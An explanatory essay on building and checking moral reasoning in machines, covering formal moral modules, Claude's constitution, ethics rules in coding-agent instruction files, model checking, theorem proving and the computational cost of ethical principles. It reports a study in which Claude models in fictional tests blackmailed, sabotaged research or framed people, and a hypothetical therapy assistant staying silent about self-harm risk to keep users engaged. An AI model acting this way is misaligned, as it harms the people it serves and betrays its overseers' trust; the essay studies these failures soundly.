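- The *Guard* checks that the action belongs to a permissible type and blocks it if it doesn't.

The Moral Module represents reasons as defaults with priorities, following Horty. A human or committee, called the Moral Advisor, corrects the module by naming the action it should have required and the reason.

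Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an AI therapy assistant. It starts with two defaults: protect private data, and follow the patient's explicit wishes. Wishes have priority over privacy. The patient then says that they are going to the park to hurt themselves:

| Situation | Reasons that apply | Permissible |
|---|---|---|
| Original rules | the patient's location is private | protect the location |
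| After the adviser's correction | foreseeable harm outranks privacy | report the risk |
| The patient also asks the assistant not to intervene | foreseeable harm and the patient's wish, unranked | report the risk, or follow the wish |

With the original rules, the assistant does nothing. The adviser objects that it should have reported the risk, and the Moral Module adds a default rule for foreseeable harm. If the assistant then decides to report the risk by phone, the Guard can block the call unless it is to an emergency number.

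The case in the bottom row is a weak point. Nobody has ranked preventing harm against following the patient's wish, so the Moral Module permits both and the Decision-Making Module chooses. Jahn and colleagues suggest that the Decision-Making Module might estimate the real danger, but they also let it consider its own objective. If that objective were to keep patients using the service, the module might stay silent for that reason, and the Guard would allow the silence. The part of the system that pursues the task would then have settled the hardest moral question, which separating it from the Moral Module was supposed to prevent. The adviser could rank the two reasons, but only after someone noticed that the ranking was missing.

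The formal rules also depend on informal judgements. The system has to detect that a message reveals a foreseeable risk, and the Guard has to determine whether a particular call counts as reporting it. Jahn and colleagues allow neural networks to help the Guard interpret what it observes, so a clear rule can still fail if the system misreads a message. They mention two proof-of-concept implementations, but the therapy cases are illustrations, and a full evaluation is still to come.

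### Principles in ordinary language

Developers of large language models usually skip the formal rules and describe the behaviour they want in prose. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes at length the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models. Anthropic uses it in training and treats it as the final authority on Claude's character, but admits that Claude may not always live up to it. The company prefers to explain its principles so that Claude can apply them in new situations instead of "mechanically following specific rules", as quoted in BCS's *From compliance to comprehension*.

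There is some evidence that teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour works better than only showing it good behaviour. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested older Claude models in fictional situations that tempted them to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 initially misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 similar situations in which an AI resisted the temptation reduced the rate only to 15%. When the training examples also contained more explicit reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%.

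A much smaller set of examples, in which Claude advised users about their own dilemmas, worked equally well. This result is more impressive because the examples didn't resemble the test, so the model can't simply have learned to recognise it. In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs together reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that written principles can determine what a model learns from examples. They first trained models on documents about a "Model Spec", a description of intended behaviour, and then trained them on demonstrations. Two models trained on the same demonstrations could end up with different values if their Model Specs differed.

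These results measure rates of behaviour and don't show that a model consults a principle when it decides. Kutasov and colleagues found that models which remembered the constitution better also tended to behave better, which suggests they had done more than memorise it. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. The reasoning in the training examples was also the explanation Claude gives to users, which may differ from the process that produces its choices.

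#### Instructions for coding agents

Users can also give a trained model principles in writing. Programmers who work with AI coding agents often keep instruction files alongside their code, which the agents read before they start. For *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) collected 41,050 of these files and analysed the 40,079 in English. They found ethics-related statements in 39.4% of the files and 61.5% of the projects.

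Those figures depend on a broad definition. Gao and colleagues used language models to match statements to eight Australian government principles, and they note that some of the matches may just be good engineering. Many of the rules are practical. Accountability usually means asking a person before doing something irreversible, and transparency means admitting what the agent hasn't tested. Fairness means translation and accessibility. They studied 93 fairness files closely, and none mentioned discrimination.

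Some projects' instructions contradict each other. Most files that mention credit for AI work require the agent to disclose its involvement, but some forbid any trace of it. Gao and colleagues also stress that nobody has tested whether agents follow the ethical instructions in these files.

### What changes when rules have no fixed meaning

Prose rules cover far more situations than formal ones. A programmer who writes "ask before doing anything irreversible" doesn't have to list every irreversible action, because a language model can already roughly identify such actions. Anyone who can write can propose or criticise such a rule, whereas Principles2Plan is designed for users who can read planning code.

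The main loss when a language model applies a moral rule is that the same rule and facts no longer guarantee the same verdict. Two models may give different answers about whether deleting a file is irreversible when a backup exists, and so may two versions of the same model. Nobody can calculate in advance which formal properties the rule has. Conflicts are also harder to find, because a language model given two incompatible instructions may follow one without mentioning the other, whereas a logic program with two incompatible strict constraints has no answer set.

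Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *(No) Separation of Concerns*, point out that a sentence in an instruction file records what a team wants but doesn't enforce it. They recommend adding automatic checks where possible and referring other choices to a person. One of their examples shows how hard it is to decide in advance what an instruction requires. An agent instructed to stay in one folder notices an exposed password in another. It could fix the problem, report it or ignore it, and the instruction doesn't cover reporting.

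Cheong and colleagues also argue that ethics in software work can't be confined to a separate module, because moral choices often look like technical details. For example, an agent adding a feature may also decide how long to keep users' data. This is a serious problem for a design like GRACE, whose Moral Module can only apply reasons that somebody has given it. But once someone has noticed the issue, a separate module is a good place to record a rule about it.

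Formal rules can also be too narrow. One settings file in Gao and colleagues' collection blocks the command `git reset` because it had repeatedly destroyed people's work. The block reliably stops that command, but an agent could destroy the same work by deleting the folder. The instruction "don't destroy anyone's work" covers both cases, but it works only if the agent recognises them and obeys. A team can use both, blocking commands that have already caused damage and relying on the instruction for mistakes it hasn't yet seen.

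## How is a system checked against its principles?

Checking a moral machine involves three separate questions:

- Does the code implement the formal rule?
- Does the formal rule express the principle that people had in mind?
- Does the machine's model describe the world correctly?

Suppose a doctor's program wrongly permits Alpha, the treatment that kills more patients than it cures. The programmer may have typed `>` instead of `<`, which a logician could find from the code and the formula alone. The hospital may have wanted a stricter principle than the benefit-cost rule, in which case somebody has to ask the people who wanted the rule. Or someone may have entered 2 deaths instead of 20, which somebody would need the trial data to check.

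Engineers call it *verification* to check that a system meets its specification, and *validation* to check that the specification is the right one.

### Finding mistakes in the code

The misspelt name in Berreby and colleagues' printed code, which makes the doctrine of double effect skip its test of proportion, is a mistake of implementation. Berreby and colleagues published six verdicts under the doctrine, for three treatments and two theories of the good. The misspelling would change only one of them:

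| Theory of the good | Version | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | published results | impermissible | permissible | impermissible |
| Helpfulness | code as printed | permissible | permissible | impermissible |
| Right to life | published results | permissible | permissible | impermissible |
| Right to life | code as printed | permissible | permissible | impermissible |

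A tester who checked only the right to life would find nothing wrong. The mistake about group weights in the same listing is even easier to miss, because it has no effect when all the weights are equal, as they are in both published runs.

Some mistakes are visible without running any cases. Dyoub and Lisi translate a set of rules into a Petri net, a diagram of conditions and the steps that connect them, and search it for four kinds of structural error:

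- *Incompleteness:* a rule has a condition that nothing can establish, or a conclusion that nothing uses.
- *Inconsistency:* the rules lead to both a statement and its negation.
- *Circularity:* a chain of rules leads back to its own starting point.
- *Redundancy:* a rule adds nothing to the others.

The misspelling is an example of incompleteness because one line has the condition `imp(benefitsCosts,A)` (`imp` is short for "impermissible"), and no rule concludes it. A checker has to compare the whole expression to find the error. Comparing only the name `imp` would miss it, because many other rules have conclusions that use `imp`.

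A structural check doesn't show whether a rule serves its purpose. If a programmer reversed the inequality in the benefit-cost rule, the program would permit Alpha and forbid Beta and Gamma, but it would still pass the structural check. Running a test case with known totals would reveal the mistake.

### When everyone approves the rules

If a system's rules are explicit, the people affected can read and approve them. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, argue that this does not make the system correct by construction, citing a smart home they helped to build.

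The home followed the doctrine of double effect. During a fire at night, it was supposed to turn on the lights and evacuate everyone. Its model contained this chain of causes:

lights on (−1) → people can see → people leave → people are safe (+10)

The model gave the lights a value of −1 for the electricity they used. Each value looks reasonable, and the total is +9. But the doctrine of double effect forbids using a bad effect as a means to a good one, and the lights were a means to the evacuation, so the home's system ruled out evacuating.

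The developers couldn't agree at first on how to fix this. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards changing the model, so that having the lights on is neutral and leads separately to the use of electricity, which helps nobody escape. But a modeller could excuse pushing a man in front of a trolley in the same way, by saying that his body stops the trolley and his death is a separate effect that saves nobody. It seems safer to change the rule so that the ban on harmful means covers only harm to people, which would also let the military drone sacrifice itself. The home could then turn on its lights, and pushing the man would still be impermissible as long as the model treated his death as the means.

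In the simplified model that Dennis and Fisher print, moving the cost of the electricity would not be enough to get the occupants out of the burning house. Their version of the doctrine also requires at least one intended effect to be good. The only effect with a positive value is that people are safe, and the model doesn't list it as intended, so someone would have to change that too.

Small changes to the values can also change the verdict. Dennis's slides, *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, give leaving the house a value of −1 as well. The doctrine then forbids evacuation even in daylight, because leaving is the means to safety.

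### Model checking

A better safeguard than approval is to state what the home must do, such as "always evacuate in a fire", and search for a situation in which it fails. A *model checker* searches every possible run of a modelled system for one that violates the stated property, whereas ordinary testing covers only the runs that someone thought of trying.

Dennis, Fisher and their colleagues use a model checker called AJPF, which explores the runs of the agent's actual program. This avoids the risk that a separate model would differ from the program. The checker still needs a model of everything outside the program, such as the weather, the people nearby and the results of each action.

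#### An aircraft that has to land

ETHAN, the program for unmanned aircraft that ranks plans by the principles they violate, was an early subject. In one scenario, the aircraft has to make an emergency landing. Its policy treats harm to people as the worst outcome, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property. Four landing sites may be available:

| Site | What landing there violates |
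|---|---|
| Empty field | nothing |
| Empty public road | protection of property |
| Field with power lines | protection of property |
| Field with people in it | protection of people |

The checker tried every combination of available sites and confirmed that the aircraft lands on the road only if there is no empty field. Of the 15 combinations with at least one site, eight include the empty field and six others include the road or the power lines. In the last one, only the field with people remains, and the policy selects it as the least bad plan available.

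According to Dennis, the team varied the aircraft's situation in three ways:

- They used anonymous plans and tried every combination of violated principles.
- They fixed the plans and their effects, and varied which plans were available.
- They fixed the plans and their effects, and varied whether each plan succeeded.

A check with anonymous plans tests the code, while a check with named landing sites also tests the policy. If someone entered the policy in reverse order, with property at the top and people at the bottom, the check with anonymous plans would still pass, because the aircraft would follow the policy it had. The check with named sites would fail if it required the aircraft to choose a road over a field full of people.

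In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) prove that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan, but only "to the best of its beliefs". The proof assumes that each plan comes with a correct list of the principles it would violate. If a camera fails to detect people in a field, an aircraft may land among them without violating the proven property.

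#### A robot beside a hole

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, applied the same method to the robot that tries to keep people from falling into a hole. The checker could handle only a finite number of situations and needed all the code in Java, so they rewrote the decision program and replaced the laboratory floor with a five-by-five grid.

The hole is in the centre, and the robot and two humans start along one side. At each step, the robot can move to any square, and each human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The checker proved that the robot always reaches its target. It could not prove that the humans never fall in, because the hole is sometimes between the robot and a human, and the robot would fall in before reaching the human.

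The team therefore tried a weaker property. Dennis's slides describe it as follows: if the robot can always find a safe path to a human it believes is in danger, that human doesn't fall in. Let D mean that the robot believes the human is in danger, P that it believes it has a safe path, and H that it believes the human has fallen in. With □ for "always", the description and the formula printed in the 2015 paper are different:

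- Description: □(D → P) → □¬H
- Printed formula: □(D ∧ P) → □¬H

The printed formula applies only to runs in which the human is in danger at every moment. There are no such runs, because a human has to move at least once before the robot can detect any danger. The formula would therefore be true even if the robot ignored everyone, so proving it does not show that the robot responds to danger. The team may well have checked the right formula and printed the wrong one, as probably happened with Berreby and colleagues' misspelling.

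Dennis and colleagues also used another model checker, PRISM, to calculate probabilities. In the model, the robot always saves one human, but the other falls in 71.9% of the time. The physical robot was much less likely to save at least one human, or to save both. Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the model's crude grid, on which the robot can reach any square in one step. Which human falls in also depends on an arbitrary detail of the program, which always sends the robot to the same far corner first.

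To get a result that didn't depend on the grid, they also checked the decision program on its own. They gave it four unnamed actions, each with any combination of four outcomes: the human falls in, the robot falls in, the human has a collision, or the robot has a collision. This makes 16 possibilities for each action and 65,536 altogether. The checker proved two properties:

- If the selected action leads to the human falling in, so does every other action.
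- If the selected action leads to the robot falling in, every other action leads to the human falling in, the robot falling in or the human having a collision.

The program follows its priorities correctly, but they aren't obviously the right ones. The robot would throw itself into the hole to avoid bumping into someone. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their language can't yet express a preference for a minor harm to a human over the destruction of the robot. The program also considers one action at a time, so it doesn't detect when a harmless action will leave only harmful ones available.

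### Theorem proving

Instead of working through cases as a model checker does, a *theorem prover* derives conclusions from axioms, so it can establish results about infinitely many cases. For example, a short proof shows that the benefit-cost rule forbids every purely harmful action, however long its list of effects. An ordinary search could confirm this only for lists up to some length.

One early project mechanised John Horty's logic of what agents ought to do. In 2005, according to Dyoub and Lisi, Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello recast Murakami's axioms for the logic as a system of step-by-step deduction and implemented it in a theorem prover called Athena. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024) has the further aim of providing procedures for Horty's logic that produce a certificate showing why a formula is valid or invalid, so that a sceptic can inspect the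 certificate instead of trusting the program.

Richer logics are harder to automate. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, explain that the logic used for the doctrine of double effect needs new proof methods because its requirements differ from those of other modal logics. This logic combines obligations and beliefs with the quantifiers "all" and "some". If a logic allows unrestricted use of these quantifiers, no program can decide every formula, so a prover may search forever without finding a proof or a counterexample.

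#### Borrowing a general-purpose prover

Another approach is to translate a moral logic into a language that existing theorem provers support. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) presents LogiKEy, a framework that translates deontic logics into higher-order logic, a very expressive general language. "It is obligatory that p" becomes "p is true in every ideal world". Provers such as Isabelle/HOL can then reason about obligations without special extensions.

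This makes it practical to test a set of rules before any robot uses them. A prover could find the contradiction that standard deontic logic produces in the case of the household robot and the antique vase. The designer could then switch to a different deontic logic and run the same rules again.

Lavanya Singh's *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) uses Isabelle/HOL to formalise Kant's categorical imperative. Singh also tests whether the formal version has the properties that philosophers expect of Kant's theory. Such tests check whether a rule expresses its principle. A critic can see from them exactly which property to reject, though they can't settle disputes about what Kant meant.

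#### Fairness over time

*Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics* (T.V. and Rao, 2025) applies theorem proving to two programs that contain no moral principles of their own: COMPAS, which predicts whether people will reoffend, and a program that predicts whether to approve a loan. The paper's logic combines "obligatory" and "permitted" with "always", "eventually" and "until", so it can express a requirement such as "the system must never base a decision on gender".

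In this logic, proving that a system has an obligation doesn't prove that the system meets it, because an obligation describes ideal worlds and the actual world may not be one of them. To detect a violation, the prover also needs facts about what the system did, which T.V. and Rao take from real data and predictions. They report that both systems violate some important properties of fairness and non-discrimination but satisfy others.

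What a fairness check shows depends on how it defines fairness. Suppose a loan program never uses gender but gives lower scores to applicants with career breaks. It passes a test that forbids decisions explicitly based on gender, but it may still refuse more women than men, so it could fail a test that compares approval rates.

Words about time need similar care. A record of a system's behaviour can show that it broke a rule containing "always". But a duty to delete someone's data "eventually" needs a deadline before any record can show a breach, because otherwise the system might still delete the data later.

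Drechsler and Plump include deadlines in their proposed rules. One example is meant to require assistance within a short period after the system detects a threat to life, written as `next_a[1..2]`. In PSL, the specification language they draw on, `next_a` means that a condition holds at every step in the range, while `next_e` means that it holds at one or more steps. As written, a robot that finished helping at the first step would violate the rule.

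### Where the facts come from

Every proof described so far starts from symbols such as "in danger" or "violates autonomy". Something has to produce these symbols from camera images or conversations. In one of Drechsler and Plump's examples, an assistant can pressure a user with misleading emotional appeals or present the facts and leave the decision to the user. Their program chooses the honest approach if its input labels the pressure as manipulation. If the input labels the pressure as friendly encouragement, the program may choose to pressure the user without making any error in its reasoning.

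Systems that learn are harder to check because they often have no readable rules and may change after the check. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) concludes that complete formal verification of a complex system is probably unrealistic, and that formal methods can provide only some of the evidence.

Researchers have since extended these methods to some learned behaviour. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) presents an algorithm that checks whether a trained agent has the right obligations, and another that changes its behaviour to meet them. The paper illustrates the algorithms on small grid worlds and on simplified models of neural networks. A result about a simplified model applies to the network only to the extent that the two behave alike.

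Dennis and Fisher suggest another safeguard for a machine that learns its users' values and stores them as explicit rules. It could retest itself on standard scenarios after each change and warn someone if the new values led to unusual verdicts. A home that learned to save electricity, for example, could rerun the fire scenario before applying what it had learned.

### Testing by agreement

Researchers can also compare a machine's verdicts with people's. Anderson and colleagues proposed an ethical Turing test, in which an ethicist and the machine face the same dilemmas. The machine passes if enough of its answers match the ethicist's. The test requires no access to the machine's code, so it works for a learned system as well as for a logic program.

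The percentage of test cases on which a program agrees with an ethicist can hide a serious fault. Suppose a test has 100 cases. In 95 of them, one option is harmless and the other hurts somebody for no benefit. In the other five, a surgeon could kill a visitor to save several patients. If the ethicist rejects these killings, an act-utilitarian program would disagree on those five cases and still score 95%. A program whose only five mistakes were about minor discourtesies would get the same score.

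Some tests include only easy cases. The ETHICS dataset, as Zhong and colleagues describe it, covers justice, duties, virtues, utilitarianism and common-sense morality, but deliberately leaves out ambiguous situations. This makes the dataset's answers reliable. But different principles mostly agree in clear cases, so a high score doesn't show which principle a system follows or how it would behave in a dilemma.

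Public opinion is another standard. In 2021, Jiang and colleagues trained a language model called Delphi on a large collection of people's moral judgements, which it matched with high accuracy. Critics objected that Delphi treated a description of what people think as a guide to what is right. They also questioned whether the examples were representative, and argued that automating moral answers discourages debate. Users found that they could get the answer they wanted by rewording the question.

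In a society that approved of slavery, a program could have matched public opinion perfectly and been badly wrong. Agreement with public opinion can also fall when a program starts to follow its principle more closely. For example, if a programmer fixes a fault in a strict ban on lying so that it also covers polite lies, the program will agree less with people who think such lies are harmless.

Still, if nearly everyone rejects a system's verdict, someone should find out why. The cause can be a simple oversight, as in the smart home case. Comparing a system's verdicts with people's judgments is most useful for finding cases to investigate, and is much weaker as proof that the system is right.

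### How often do researchers check their systems?

In their 2025 survey, Zhong and colleagues found no evaluation in nearly half of the papers they examined on top-down systems, which apply stated rules or theories. They don't count walking the reader through an example as an evaluation. They think evaluations may be missing mainly because many of the proposed systems are unfinished and can't yet run.

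Most papers on systems that learn from examples include an evaluation. These systems are easier to test because their developers already have a collection of judgements and can hold some back, while developers of logic programs have to create test cases and defend the expected answers. More frequent evaluation therefore doesn't mean that systems that learn from examples are safer.

The survey also found no standard measure of success. Researchers often invent their own criteria, and their test problems range from broad moral questions to low-level decisions in a particular scenario. Nobody can compare the results of a robot that obeys Asimov's laws in a laboratory with those of a program that matches survey answers, though both have passed a test. Computing time is easier to compare, but it doesn't measure whether the decisions are good.

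Several groups have started to build shared tools. Zhong and colleagues mention a public collection of dilemmas, a program that generates test cases, and Ethical Smart Grid, a simulator in which learning agents share a supply of energy. Teams that use the same dilemma also need to encode it the same way. Otherwise, two teams could test their systems on the burning building case and get different verdicts only because one listed the damage as a harm.

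Formal properties could be used to test a system without agreement on which plans are right. For example, a tester can look for violations of the Aizerman property by removing impermissible plans and seeing whether any remaining impermissible plan becomes permissible.

### Which principles take the most computing?

A principle is of little use to a robot that can't apply it in time. Zhong and colleagues record that Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel proved in 2020 that planning has different computational complexities under different ethical principles. The definitions of the principles make it clear why they differ:

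| Principle | What a program must do to check a plan | How the work grows |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on bad actions | look up each action | in proportion to the plan's length |
| Benefit-cost rule with a fixed baseline | simulate the plan once and score the result | in proportion to the plan's length |
| Do no harm | consider skipping every subset of the plan's actions | up to double with each extra action |
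| Act utilitarianism | rule out every better result that any plan could reach | as hard as planning itself |

Checking a plan against the "do no harm" principle may mean trying every subset of its actions. A plan with 10 actions has 1,024 subsets, and one with 30 has more than a billion. A well-designed program can often avoid trying them all, but probably not always.

Suppose an alarm is hurting people's ears, and a robot plans to turn on 30 switches and then press a reset button. The button silences the alarm only if the switches meet a list of conditions, such as "switch 1 is on or switch 7 is off". With every switch on, the alarm keeps ringing. The plan does harm if leaving some of the switches off would have silenced the alarm. Checking the plan for harm therefore means deciding whether any pattern of switches meets all the conditions. This is the satisfiability problem, and nobody knows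 a method that solves it quickly in every case.

Checking a choice against act utilitarianism means checking whether any other option has a better outcome. This is easy for a short list of options, but hard when the options are all the plans that a robot could carry out. If one goal has a value of 1, everything else has a value of 0, and the goal isn't yet true, then doing nothing is permissible exactly when no plan reaches the goal. A program that could always judge whether doing nothing was permissible could therefore tell whether any given planning problem had a solution. That problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as satisfiability and probably harder.

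Checking the harm principles of Limarga and colleagues takes a similar amount of computation if nobody lists the plans in advance. To establish that a harm is unavoidable, a program has to show that no plan avoids it.

In a wider analysis published in 2024, Stenseke concluded that most of the problems posed by consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics are intractable in general. The causes include the number of combinations, uncertainty about outcomes and the choices of other agents. A ban on bad actions takes little computation to check only because someone has already labelled the actions. If the ban instead covers anything that leads to a death, the program has to predict consequences, as it does under consequentialism.

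These results concern the hardest cases, and many everyday decisions are much easier. A designer can also reduce the work by limiting the options or accepting an approximate check. For example, a robot could test the effect of skipping one action at a time, which takes 30 checks for a 30-action plan instead of a billion, but it would then permit the plan with two fatal doses of poison.
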